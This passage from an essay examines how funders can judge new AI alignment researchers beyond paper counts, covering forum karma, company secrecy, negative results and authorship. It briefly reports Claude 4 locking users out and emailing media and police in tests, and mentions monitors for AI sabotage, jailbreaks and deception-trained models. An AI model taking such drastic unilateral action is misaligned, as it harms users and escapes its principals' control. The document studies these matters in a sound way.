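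Even arXiv can reject good work. Its moderators twice rejected the grokking analysis by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once as a PDF of the forum post and once as a version properly typeset in LaTeX. An expanded version appeared on arXiv as a paper five months after the post. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, advised forum writers in 2022 that work that took less than 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv, and that a first research project usually isn't good enough. Three hundred hours is seven and a half forty-hour weeks. By that standard, many newcomers shouldn't have a preprint by the end of a fellowship, and a funder who expects one is asking for work that isn't ready.

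A deeper objection is that writing papers changes which questions people study. One researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment estimated that writing for machine learning conferences would halve the useful work some people do, or cut it further if it changed which projects they chose. That researcher reached neuroscientists in other ways, including by talking to those who had written papers. Another critic asked why funders should add a dozen people to the thousands whose income already depends on output that others can easily assess. Krueger's supporters replied that those thousands are not paid to work on alignment. They also argued that researchers tend to publish too little because they put in all the time and effort but get only part of the benefit.

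That last argument is a good reason to help people publish, for instance by paying an editor to turn their best posts into papers, but a weaker reason to judge a newcomer's usefulness by whether they have written a paper. Someone who has produced a sound result and explained it clearly in a post has done the harder part, and seeing them spend three weeks on formatting will tell us little more about their ability. But if nobody outside their circle has examined their work, submitting it to arXiv or a conference is an easy way to find out whether it is sound.

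### Karma and the yearly review

Counting posts would give credit to people like the 19 camp participants who produced only informal work. It would also give a quick note the same weight as six months of experiments, so a funder may be tempted to use the forum's own scores to tell them apart.

A LessWrong post's score, called karma, is the total weight of its upvotes minus that of its downvotes. The weight of a vote depends on how much karma the voter has earned. According to a guide by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a complete newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. Under the defaults described in *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a post starts with a strong upvote from its author.

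Suppose a trainee with 1,000 karma publishes a post, and three friends with 10,000 karma each give it a strong upvote. The post now has 33 points, 6 from the trainee's own vote and 9 from each friend, although nobody else has read it. A newcomer with no karma would need 32 ordinary votes from other newcomers to match that.

*Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* is a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same software. One critic there objects that insiders can have 16 times the voting power of outsiders and that this encourages groupthink. A defender replies that the weighting protects the quality of discussion from an influx of new people. Both could be right. Experienced users may well judge posts better, but a funder who relies on their votes mostly learns what established members like.

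The site's users are told to upvote what they want to see more of, so votes don't measure accuracy. They favor a timely, readable post about AI strategy over a correct but difficult proof. If a trainee's funding depended on karma, they would have an incentive to write about the latest model release.

The forum's yearly review is a better guide, because users judge whether posts still seem important about a year after the end of the year in which they appeared. Users first nominate posts, then review them, and finally vote. Each user has 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them, so a vote of 1 uses 1 point and a vote of 9 uses 45. Someone who wanted to give friends' posts the maximum vote of 9 would have enough points for only eleven posts.

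*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* covers the latest completed round. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of those 671, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the final list, or about 1% of all posts from that year. Carlsmith wrote six of the 50. The list covers every subject on the site, so the share of new alignment researchers with a post on it must be tiny. The review also takes much longer than a conference decision. A trainee who posts in March 2026 will probably have to wait until early 2028 for the result.

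The review has weaknesses of its own. Only 363 people voted, and only 135 of them cast six or more votes. The organisers multiply each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so long-standing members have the most influence here too. Voters who care only about AI have a reason to vote down posts on other topics. A post's first review helps it qualify for the final vote even if the review is critical, which discourages people from criticising weak posts. Criticism of popular posts is more useful because the site can display a critical review with at least 10 karma beside the winning post, as it does with an objection to a prominent post on AI control, whereas a CV entry that says "accepted at ICML" doesn't show any criticism of the paper.

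### Machine-written posts

A long, fluent post used to show that its author had spent some time on it. Language models have removed most of that evidence, and LessWrong has been tightening its rules in response. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* sets out the current rules, which date from March 2026. They cover text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human text that a model substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a block labelled with the model's name or in a collapsible section. Light editing by a model is exempt, as are code and research done with a model's help. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI-text detector, including posts by established users.

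The moderators reason that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. It is a bad sign if a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim that the author neither wrote nor agrees with. This also matters to a funder, who wants to know what the trainee understands.

The boundary between light and heavy editing is difficult to enforce. Nanda objected that several of his popular posts, which he had dictated and a model had tidied up, seemed to need the label. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and that none would have triggered the detector. Another user, two-thirds of the way through a long series written in much the same way, was at first very happy with the results. The user later called the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" in a comment under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* and was rewriting everything by hand.

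Disclosure by authors has not worked well elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum tried it and found that some people disclosed AI use unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort machine text with a note claiming they had edited it heavily. In July 2026 the forum began a trial of automatic labels based on a detector's score. But a detector can show only how a text was probably written. A trainee could have a model run a pointless experiment and then write up the result in their own words. The post would pass every check, and a funder who counts posts would treat it as productive work.

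## Allowing for research kept inside AI companies

Counting forum posts as well as papers wouldn't help measure the productivity of Ben, the invented researcher whose company fixed a flaw in its monitoring system and didn't disclose it. After two years he has neither papers nor posts, and an outsider can't tell whether he has done a lot or nothing. His work may be waiting for the company's approval, or the company may have decided to keep it secret. He may have done engineering that nobody would write a paper about. His work may also be public, but in a document that doesn't show which part was his.

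### Papers that come out late

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people with knowledge of the matter said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

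It is unclear how many alignment papers count as strategic. A trainee who finishes a strategic paper eight months after joining publishes it six months later, in month 14, so a funder who checks after a year won't find it.

Huang and Weinberg reported in autumn 2025, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, that Meta had also added a review step for its research lab FAIR. heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since a review can delay a paper without stopping it.

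Not all of the delay is due to secrecy. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there is a "substantial lag" between when a test is good enough to inform the company's decisions and when it is robust enough for a paper. Under the definition used here, the researcher who built the test counts as productive from the earlier date.

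OpenAI made small results easier to publish in December 2025, when it opened an alignment blog for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. According to OpenAI's *Hello World*, the blog includes work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of the alignment team wrote that there was more safety research inside the company than they had expected. Much of it was too short or informal for the main blog, and most OpenAI researchers aren't on LessWrong. The new blog complicates comparisons between cohorts, since its existence alone may lead a trainee who joined OpenAI in 2026 to publish sooner than one who joined in 2024.

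### Work the company withholds

The companies' public statements leave them free to withhold some research. In 2022, OpenAI committed to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", in a statement reposted as *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. Anthropic describes its output as "a steady stream of safety-oriented research", which doesn't rule out keeping some of it private.

The best evidence that a lot of alignment work is missing from the public record comes from DeepMind's AGI safety team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list dozens of the team's publications, but they also say the team has not yet published its experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot errors. Those experiments take up most of the effort in one of the team's research areas. Most of the team's work on mitigations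 for severe risks is also unpublished.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a MATS fellow, expresses confidence that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confidence about why, and warns that parts of the argument are speculative. It proposes several self-interested motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead of its rivals when regulation tightens. It might also hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it.

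The fellow gathered conflicting accounts from seven current or former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Calvin French-Owen, writing about his time at OpenAI, said most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said most of its research on existential risk does get published. They may have been describing different work, because French-Owen saw more people working on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm than on existential risk. Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao hadn't felt such pressure but suspected that he was unusually good at ignoring it. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution, while another former employee said OpenAI's Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. At Anthropic, two researchers described considerable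 freedom, limited by the time it takes to write up their work.

Seven people are enough to establish that companies withhold research, but not how often. The essay also acknowledges that most unpublished safety work probably has a harmless explanation. Teams are busy, and the company wants the method in use before anyone writes about it. Small engineering improvements don't feel novel enough for a paper. Some results, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, would help attackers, and others would help competitors build more capable systems.

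Former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A trainee whose first project was a fair comparison of several companies' models could therefore do it well and still have no publication.

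Even so, having no publications isn't normal for someone at a company. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities, and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models. Company researchers publish many alignment papers, but a funder can't assume that any particular researcher was allowed to publish or had time to.

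### Putting a safety method into a product

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reports that safety research and implementation are separate jobs at the leading AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers make those ideas work in a product without making the product worse in other ways.

That second job can take a long time. By Shah's account, a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. Engineers might add training data that makes the model safer, then have to drop it because it makes the model worse at something unrelated. Another example is adding probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar call this a complex change to Gemini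 because it touched so many parts of Google's systems. A researcher could spend a year on a change like that and make the product safer without producing a paper.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team increasingly needs people who want to do the obvious thing and "land it", more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. A funder who rewards papers is training people for work that this team needs less than it used to.

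But implementation work may not explain a newcomer's lack of papers. MATS Research found that companies fill implementation jobs mostly from their own engineers, because the work takes senior engineering skill and nobody can study it from outside. A recent fellow at a company is therefore more likely to have a research job, so it is worth checking which job the person has before excusing two years without a paper.

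### System cards and papers with thirty authors

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Important findings can appear there first. Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude 4 that the model would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the media and police when it was placed in scenarios with egregious wrongdoing and told to take initiative. The finding got a lot of press coverage, but whoever designed the test might have had no entry for it in a scholarly database.

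Even a system card can leave out relevant work. DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro gave no numerical results for one of its hacking tests, although Shah said the test was pretty key to the conclusion that the model stayed below a dangerous level of ability. The team was still changing the test and didn't want to publish figures it couldn't compare with later ones. Critics found this explanation suspiciously convenient, and outsiders had no way to tell whether they were right.

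Large joint papers cause the opposite problem. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has about 30 authors. Crediting each of them with a whole paper may be too generous, but fractional counting gives each about a thirtieth, even someone who wrote a third of it.

### Three papers and none

Suppose Dana and Ben finish the same fellowship and are equally able. Dana joins a non-profit. In two years she publishes a test of whether monitors catch sabotage by AI agents, then results on newer models, then a design for a better monitor. Ben joins an AI company and finds a flaw in its monitor in his first months. After his colleagues patch it, he spends most of the next year building a replacement cheap enough to run on all the company's traffic. He also runs the experiments behind two paragraphs of a system card.

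Dana has published three papers and Ben none. Her papers can help every company, while his monitor protects one company's systems today. A funder could reasonably prefer either contribution, but would be wrong to conclude from the paper count that Ben had done nothing.

The same error can change the ranking of whole programmes. Suppose two programmes have 100 trainees each, and within two years 30% of those who join companies publish, compared with 70% of those who go elsewhere.

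| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Joined companies | 20 | 60 |
| Published, at companies | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| Published, elsewhere | 56 of 80 | 28 of 40 |
| Published, overall | 62% | 46% |
| Overall, if every unpublished company researcher also did useful work | 76% | 88% |

Programme A looks 16 percentage points better than Programme B, entirely because fewer of its trainees joined companies. If all the unpublished company researchers did useful work, B would be 12 points ahead, so paper counts alone can't show which programme is better.

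One fix is to compare the two programmes' company hires with each other, and their remaining trainees with each other. This works in the example, where the programmes tie. It can fail if companies hire the strongest trainees. A's 20 hires would then be its best fifth, while B's 60 would include plenty of average researchers. B's remaining 40 would be its weakest, while A's remaining 80 would include many good ones. B would look worse in both comparisons even if the two cohorts were identical. Dropping everyone who joins a company has the same flaw, because it compares A's bottom 80 with B's bottom 40.

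### Secrecy can also hide a lack of results

It would be just as wrong to assume that everyone like Ben has a secret success. Suppose half of new researchers do useful work within two years, wherever they go. At companies, 40% of the useful ones publish and so do 20% of the others. Elsewhere the figures are 90% and 50%. (These assumptions give the 30% and 70% in the table.) The chance that someone with no paper has done useful work is then:

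- at a company: 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 43%
- elsewhere: 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

A missing paper should lower a funder's opinion of Dana a lot and of Ben only a little. It shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of Ben, so a funder who wants to credit him needs other evidence.

Unpublished work may be less valuable on average. One of the Anthropic researchers in the closed-door essay said that teams weigh how useful a result is against the effort of publishing it, so weaker results are more likely to stay inside. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of about 60,000 AI researchers, found that those in industry published fewer papers a year but received about twice as many citations for each. The study suggests that they write up only what seems worth the effort. But companies have the most reason to hide methods that work very well, which would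 make unpublished work more valuable. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the study predates the recent restrictions.

Effort spent on unpublished research is a poor substitute for results. Shah worries about companies advertising that they spent 1,000 hours studying a model's safety when they ignored the findings. A researcher's claim of "two years of confidential safety work" deserves the same suspicion.

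### Checking confidential work without publishing it

A confidential reference is the easiest check, and hiring managers already rely on references from people whose judgement they know. For Ben, the useful questions are factual: what he did himself, when somebody else first relied on it, and whether they still use it. A friendly manager can exaggerate, so the funder should separately ask the same questions of someone on the team that uses Ben's monitor.

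A dated internal report is stronger evidence. A reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the report at the company's office, and tell the funder only its date and whether the work was sound. The date shows how long the researcher took to become productive, without the added months of review and embargo. The closed-door essay proposes outside audits of companies' safety research on similar terms, and Shah favours auditors who see the details and publish a redacted report. Both proposals concern the safety of whole companies, and a company may not go to this trouble over one person's grant, but it might agree to a single visit covering several alumni of a programme. The reviewer should ask for a list of everything each person worked on, because otherwise the company or the researcher will pick the best report.

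If the company uses Ben's monitor, it can confirm that without explaining how the monitor works. Because a safeguard can be in use and still do very little, the reviewer should also ask how many simulated attacks got through before and after the company started using the monitor, how many false alarms it causes, and which parts Ben built.

Sometimes the funder can wait for the company to publish. DeepMind's team, for example, eventually published part of what it had learned about probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*. When such a paper appears, the funder can ask when the method was first used and record that date. Waiting won't help with work that is too dangerous to publish at all.

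A funder comparing programmes can check a random sample of researchers instead of everyone. Programme B has 42 company researchers without a paper. Suppose a reviewer examines ten of them at random and finds that four have done useful work. Applying that share to all 42 adds about 17 people and raises B's total from 46% to 63%. With only ten checks the range is still wide, from about 53% to 75%, but it is narrower than the range of 46% to 88% before any checks.

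## Allowing for negative results and slow projects

Ben had a useful result that his company wouldn't publish. Elif, another invented fellow, is free to publish but thinks she has nothing to report. She spent three months testing whether a language model's internal activity reveals that it is about to sabotage a task, and the method didn't work. She and her mentor moved on to another project without writing anything down.

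### The cost of an unreported failure

Over the next two years, ten other teams have the same idea and each spends three months on it. A short report from Elif could have saved them up to thirty team-months. The real saving would be smaller, because some teams would never see the report and because Elif might be wrong.

Say there is a 10% chance that the method works and she missed it. If all ten teams read her report and drop the idea, the expected saving is 0.9 × 30 = 27 team-months. In the other 10% of cases the field loses a working method. If that method would have been worth *L* team-months, after subtracting the time spent finding it, the expected value of the report is

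$$27-0.1L$$

so the report does more good than harm unless *L* is above 270.

The teams can do better if one of them repeats the test while the other nine wait. If the repeat also has a 10% chance of missing a method that works, independently of Elif's mistake, the expected value becomes 24.3 − 0.01*L*, which is higher than before when *L* is above 30. A two-page report can therefore be useful even if nobody treats it as conclusive.

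The saving also depends on how many teams would find it. If only three of the ten did, and all three dropped the idea, the expected saving would fall to about 8 team-months. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that scientists used to have a good excuse for not recording failures, since finding the right report could take longer than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search a huge number of reports quickly. The argument is plausible, but Lee has only proposed experiments to test parts of it, not run them.

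Failed experiments can also be useful data. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes a model that learned from old laboratory records, including failures, and recommended conditions for making new materials. Its recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failures.

### Negative results and failed attempts

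Elif's method may not work, or her code may have had a bug. Lee separates sound experiments with a negative outcome from flawed experiments, and adds a third group for cases where nobody can tell which happened. Only the first group counts as a negative result here, but a flawed experiment is worth reporting if others are likely to make the same mistake.

The first check on a negative result is whether the method had a fair chance. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports that a detector for deepfakes (AI-generated or altered images of people) at first seemed to do worse than a simpler design, but that this deficit disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. The detector's special feature still brought no detectable benefit, but anyone who had stopped at the first comparison would have reported a harm that wasn't there.

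The experiment also needs enough statistical power, meaning enough data to detect an improvement if there is one. If the usual monitor really catches 60% of sabotage attempts and Elif's catches 70%, testing each on 50 attempts gives her less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. She would need about 350 attempts per monitor for an 80% chance. Finding no improvement after 50 attempts would therefore be very little evidence about whether her method works.

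A baseline, an established method run on the same data, helps to explain a negative result. If a standard monitor catches most of the sabotage and Elif's catches none, her method or her code is at fault. If both catch none, the data may contain no sabotage to find.

Finally, explaining why a method failed helps other researchers judge how far the result applies. If Elif finds that the model shows no sign of sabotage until a few words before it acts, another team can skip every method that looks for earlier signs. In *Position*, a paper calling for more negative results in machine learning, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) want a detailed explanation where possible, but would otherwise accept an informed guess and some questions for others to pursue. That seems right for newcomers, because working out why a method failed can take longer than showing that it did.

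### How often null findings go unwritten

The best measurements come from outside AI. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. The archive lists every experiment, including those that led to nothing. The programme reviews each proposal and requires an adequate sample size, so poor design probably doesn't explain most of the null results.

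In a study of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, about 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. Of the null results they did write up, 57% were published, and once a result was written up, its strength made no significant difference to its chance of publication.

Most null results were never written up, so no reviewer saw them. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had written nothing, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication and nine had given priority to other work. Two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Writing up the remaining null results would make them available to read, but 57% of them wouldn't necessarily be published, because the researchers may have written up only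 their most publishable ones.

Some psychology journals accept registered reports, which means they review the question and method and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. They suggest that a plausible explanation is less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they are less sure about, which would account for some of the gap.

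*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. Of 82 articles, 76 reported an improvement and four reported doing worse. But 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline, such as a standard method slowed down by running at needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the standard method did better in seven.

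McGreivy and Hakim also compared those 76 articles with 60 about a machine-learning technique that researchers already knew to be slower than the standard methods. Relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the 76 articles but only 8% of the 60, and only 12% of the 60 mentioned it anywhere. They call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Research on fluid mechanics also may not be typical of machine learning.

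A similar count for alignment would need a list of every experiment people started. A fellowship could compile this list from its fellows' research plans and ask a year later what happened to each experiment.

### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into many thousands of signals, called latents, with only a few active at a time. They hoped each latent would match a concept a person could recognise. By 2025 they had put a lot of work into these tools but had no list of the model's true concepts to check the latents against.

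Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on interpretability at Google DeepMind tested the autoencoders on a practical task: recognising prompts from users who want help to cause harm. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal activity. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They expected the autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

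The linear probe did better instead, and was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team worried that the autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data for a fair test, but adding more closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A classifier could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, and they acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

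DeepMind's team couldn't say why the autoencoders did worse than the probe. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. He thought the experiment showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect it to help. The team thought their result was too weak to justify a change of direction by itself, and they also considered several other groups' disappointing results and the known faults of autoencoders.

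The team then gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. They also recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models with little compute. Google later added probes to Gemini, though this experiment may not have been the reason.

They didn't think any of this suited a paper, so they posted it as informal notes on a forum. A funder who counted only papers would have given them no credit for work that helped change a major company's research plans.

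In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders under difficult conditions and could not consistently improve on simpler methods. ICML accepted the paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they found a stronger baseline. Their first forum post on the subject was more favourable to autoencoders than the later paper, so a funder who rewarded the earliest output would have rewarded the less reliable one.

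### Whether anyone would have listened to a trainee

DeepMind's notes had advantages. Their co-authors included Nanda and Shah, both well known in the field, and the team was criticising a method it had invested in. A LessWrong moderator who chose the post for wider promotion praised it for reporting negative results and explaining the change of priorities that followed. A fellow like Elif has no large research programme to redirect. Kantamneni and Engels had Nanda and Rajamanoharan as co-authors, so their success isn't much evidence about a trainee working alone.

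Two years earlier, MATS fellows from the summer 2023 cohort had looked at a related question in a forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, which compared several ways of finding concepts inside a language model. Linear probes classified well but mostly picked up accidental patterns, and the directions they found were useless for steering the model. In the discussion that Marks joined, one of the fellows wrote that the findings should probably have received more attention. They had appeared in a formal paper only as a single figure. The fellows hadn't found DeepMind's result first, since autoencoders were just emerging and they hadn't tested them. Still, the post's reception suggests that useful baseline work by trainees can go largely unnoticed.

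A newcomer writing as BorisTheBrave had a better experience with smaller projects. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) describes several that had mostly negative results. One was about whether language models multiply numbers with a trick similar to one they use for addition. At least one reader studied the projects closely enough to comment on them in detail, which surprised BorisTheBrave.

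By the third quarter of 2025, BorisTheBrave was a MATS fellow building a test for AI control with Redwood Research. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025) describes more side projects but gives little detail about the main one, because Redwood wanted that work to meet a high standard before publication. A count of posts at that point would have included the side projects but not the test, which took up most of the fellow's time.

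### Safe extensions and risky questions

Many machine learning researchers may already be avoiding risky questions, as Goodhart's law predicts. Karl and colleagues conjecture that people who must publish regularly choose work unlikely to give a negative result. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same pressure on students, who hesitate to report negative results if they expect reviewers to reject any paper without a record score.

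A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. A trainee with one year can do two six-month projects that run an existing test on newer models, each with a 90% chance of producing a paper worth 1 unit of value. Or she can spend the year on a question with a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth 10 units, a 40% chance of a sound negative result worth 2, and a 40% chance of nothing. The example assumes that every breakthrough becomes a paper, that one in five negative results does too, as in the social-science archive, and that she posts the other negative results on a forum.

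| Project | Expected papers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe extensions | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One risky question | 0.28 | 2.8 |

The safe choice produces more than six times as many papers but about a third less value. The difference in value depends on a guess about how much the breakthrough is worth, and the two choices would tie if it were worth only 5 units. That guess doesn't affect which choice produces more papers, so a trainee whose funding depends on papers has no reason to consider what the breakthrough is worth.

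Slow projects have the same problem even when they succeed. Steven Byrnes, who studies how ideas from neuroscience might help with alignment, wrote in *My AGI safety research* that his account of human social instincts had been "years in the making". He compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. A funder who checked for a finished result after twelve months could easily have mistaken a project like this for a stalled one. The funder would learn more by asking which ideas he had ruled out since the last check, and what would make him give up on the whole approach.

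### Legible and illegible problems

Counting papers also favours problems whose importance is easy to explain. In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued that these may be the wrong problems to work on. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem because they don't realise it is there.

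On this view, solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to releasing advanced AI. That leaves less time for the illegible problems, so the work could have little value or even do harm. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai adds that researchers and funders probably neglect illegible problems because they also find them hard to understand.

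One objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, is that legible problems can be stepping stones. Researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can make progress on much more capable ones. Dai replies by questioning how strong that dependence is and asking whether other problems are even less legible and more valuable to work on.

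The argument also wrongly assumes that leaders always wait for solutions to the problems they understand. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 4 while disclosing that the model sometimes took drastic action against users in tests. If companies release systems with known problems, solving those problems makes the systems safer without necessarily bringing the release forward. Dai's conclusion that legible work may be harmful therefore seems too strong as a general rule, but the concern about neglect still holds.

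A trainee who works on a well-known jailbreak can use existing tests, and reviewers already agree that it matters. A trainee who suspects that nobody has defined an important problem correctly may need a year just to state it clearly. If she succeeds, a paper is a good way to explain the problem to others, so a paper count would eventually credit her, but she may have lost her funding by then.

### Registered reports, short reports and how people could game them

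Registered reports remove the penalty for a negative result. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that reviewers return when the study is finished to check that the researchers followed their plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. The editor can't reject the paper because of its results. Writing down a plan in advance isn't enough without that guarantee. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared psychology studies with and without such plans and found no robust evidence that the plans prevent researchers from adjusting their analysis until something looks significant.

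The full process is too slow for a 12-week fellowship. If the first review took three months, as it does at the fastest conferences, the fellowship would be ending by the time the fellow could start. A programme could instead have a mentor and one outside researcher approve the question and method in the second week. The funder would then agree to count a sound answer, whether positive or negative. For finished work, Karl and colleagues suggest that conference reviewers first judge a version of the paper with the results removed.

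Workshops offer a quicker route. The 2025 "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop (ICBINB, 2025) accepted papers with as little as two pages of main text, as long as they described at least a problem that someone had tried to solve with deep learning and the negative outcome. The 2026 workshop asked specifically for negative results about language models, including failed attempts to align them. This would suit Elif well if the deadline falls at the right time.

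The main conferences demand more. NeurIPS (2026) added a category for negative results but tells reviewers that an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped is not enough on its own. The paper must analyse the failure in depth, change how people approach an important question and contradict a widely held belief. Few first projects will meet that standard, so the new category does little for the typical trainee.

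Since most null results in the social-science archive never reached review, a funder may achieve more by asking researchers directly for a report. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up their results. A gentler option would be to hold back a small part of each grant until the researcher submits two pages on what they tried, what happened and how confident they are.

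A larger reward would create new problems. Lee warns that many low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, and Karl and colleagues worry that researchers would invent "fake failures" if conferences gave papers extra credit for describing what went wrong. A trainee can easily fail on purpose by choosing a method that nobody expected to work, tuning it badly or testing it on too few examples. With an AI agent running the experiments, she could produce fifty such failures in a week.

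A funder can make this harder by paying only for questions that an outside researcher approved in advance, and by requiring a working baseline in every report. It can also ask that researcher to name a team that would change its plans if the result were negative. Elif's project would have passed easily, since ten teams were about to try the same thing. The fifty quick failures would not have passed unless somebody had been planning to use those methods.

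## Working out what a publication says about one researcher

Suppose Elif's next project produces a better sabotage monitor, and a conference accepts the paper eleven months after her fellowship began. She is the first of five authors and her mentor is the last. Her funder now has a date for her first publication. The funder would also like to know whether she could do as well with a different mentor and colleagues, but the paper alone can't show that.

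### The mentor, the team and the computing budget

A mentor's biggest contributions may not be visible in the paper. Elif's mentor might have suggested the question, warned her off two approaches that had already failed elsewhere, and known which baseline the reviewers would ask for. A rough way to allow for this is to compare Elif with the same mentor's other fellows. If eight of the last ten published within a year, her paper barely distinguishes her from them, but if only two did, it is a better sign of her own ability. The comparison is imperfect because a sought-after mentor can choose stronger applicants, who might have published with any mentor.

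It helps to ask what would have happened to a paper without a given co-author. There might have been no paper without Elif, but Chloe joined the project in its last month and redrew some graphs, so without her the paper would have come out anyway with worse graphs.

A list of names doesn't show who did what. *Authorship conflicts in academia* (2023), a survey of researchers about disputes over credit, describes a system called CRediT, in which authors state their contributions under fourteen types. Such a statement would distinguish Elif's experiments from Chloe's graphs. But the authors write it themselves, so it can give someone too much credit, and it doesn't show how hard each part was.

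The computing budget matters too. In Elif's first project, testing both monitors on 350 simulated attacks each instead of 50 would have raised her chance of detecting a real improvement from under 20% to 80%. If each attack costs $10 to run, the larger test costs $7,000 and the smaller one $1,000. A fellow with the larger budget is therefore more than four times as likely to get a significant result from the same idea.

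Newcomers who can't afford experiments can still write reviews and position papers, but since late 2025 arXiv has required such papers in computer science to pass peer review before they are posted. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, quotes AI safety researcher Stephen Casper's objection that young people and people without much computing power write a disproportionate share of these papers.

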